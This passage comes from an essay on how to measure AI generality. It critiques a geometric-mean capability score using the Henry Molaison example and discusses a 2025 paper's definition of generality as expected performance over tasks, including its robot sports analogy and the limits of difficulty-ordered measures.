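He supports his measure by noting that 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to GPT-5's scores on the second version of ARC. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and there is no reason to expect them to match. His better argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a serious weakness can be a bottleneck. This is true of some tasks, such as a lawyer's work, which requires her both to reason and to remember her clients. Being brilliant at one will not make up for being unable to do the other. But someone who wants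 a contract translated does not care whether the translator will remember it next week. Henry Molaison, who could not form new memories, would also have had a geometric mean close to zero. That score would reflect how badly he would manage alone in a strange city, but greatly understate how well he could solve a puzzle.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would prefer to drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, and assume nothing about what produces that performance. To show that no such assumption is needed, they imagine engineers building a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains the robot to do well at all three, while another first looks for an "athletic intelligence" that would explain success at every sport. They say the first engineer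 succeeds and the second fails, because the three sports make incompatible demands.

The example shows that we can measure a broad ability without assuming a hidden quality behind it, and the working definition doesn't assume one either. Such a quality could still exist. The first robot might do well at all three sports because training gave it good balance and quick reactions, but its engineer would not need to know this to measure its ability.

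An average can hide important differences, since one system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore also look at how success changes as tasks get harder, and count a system as more general if its successes are packed closely together on the scale of difficulty. By this measure, a system that can do every very easy task and nothing else counts as more general than one that can also do every task up to ten times as hard, so the measure is not enough by itself. It also needs a single order of difficulty for all tasks, but people find it easy to count the letters in a word and hard to work out a hundred digits of pi, and for many machines it is the other way round.
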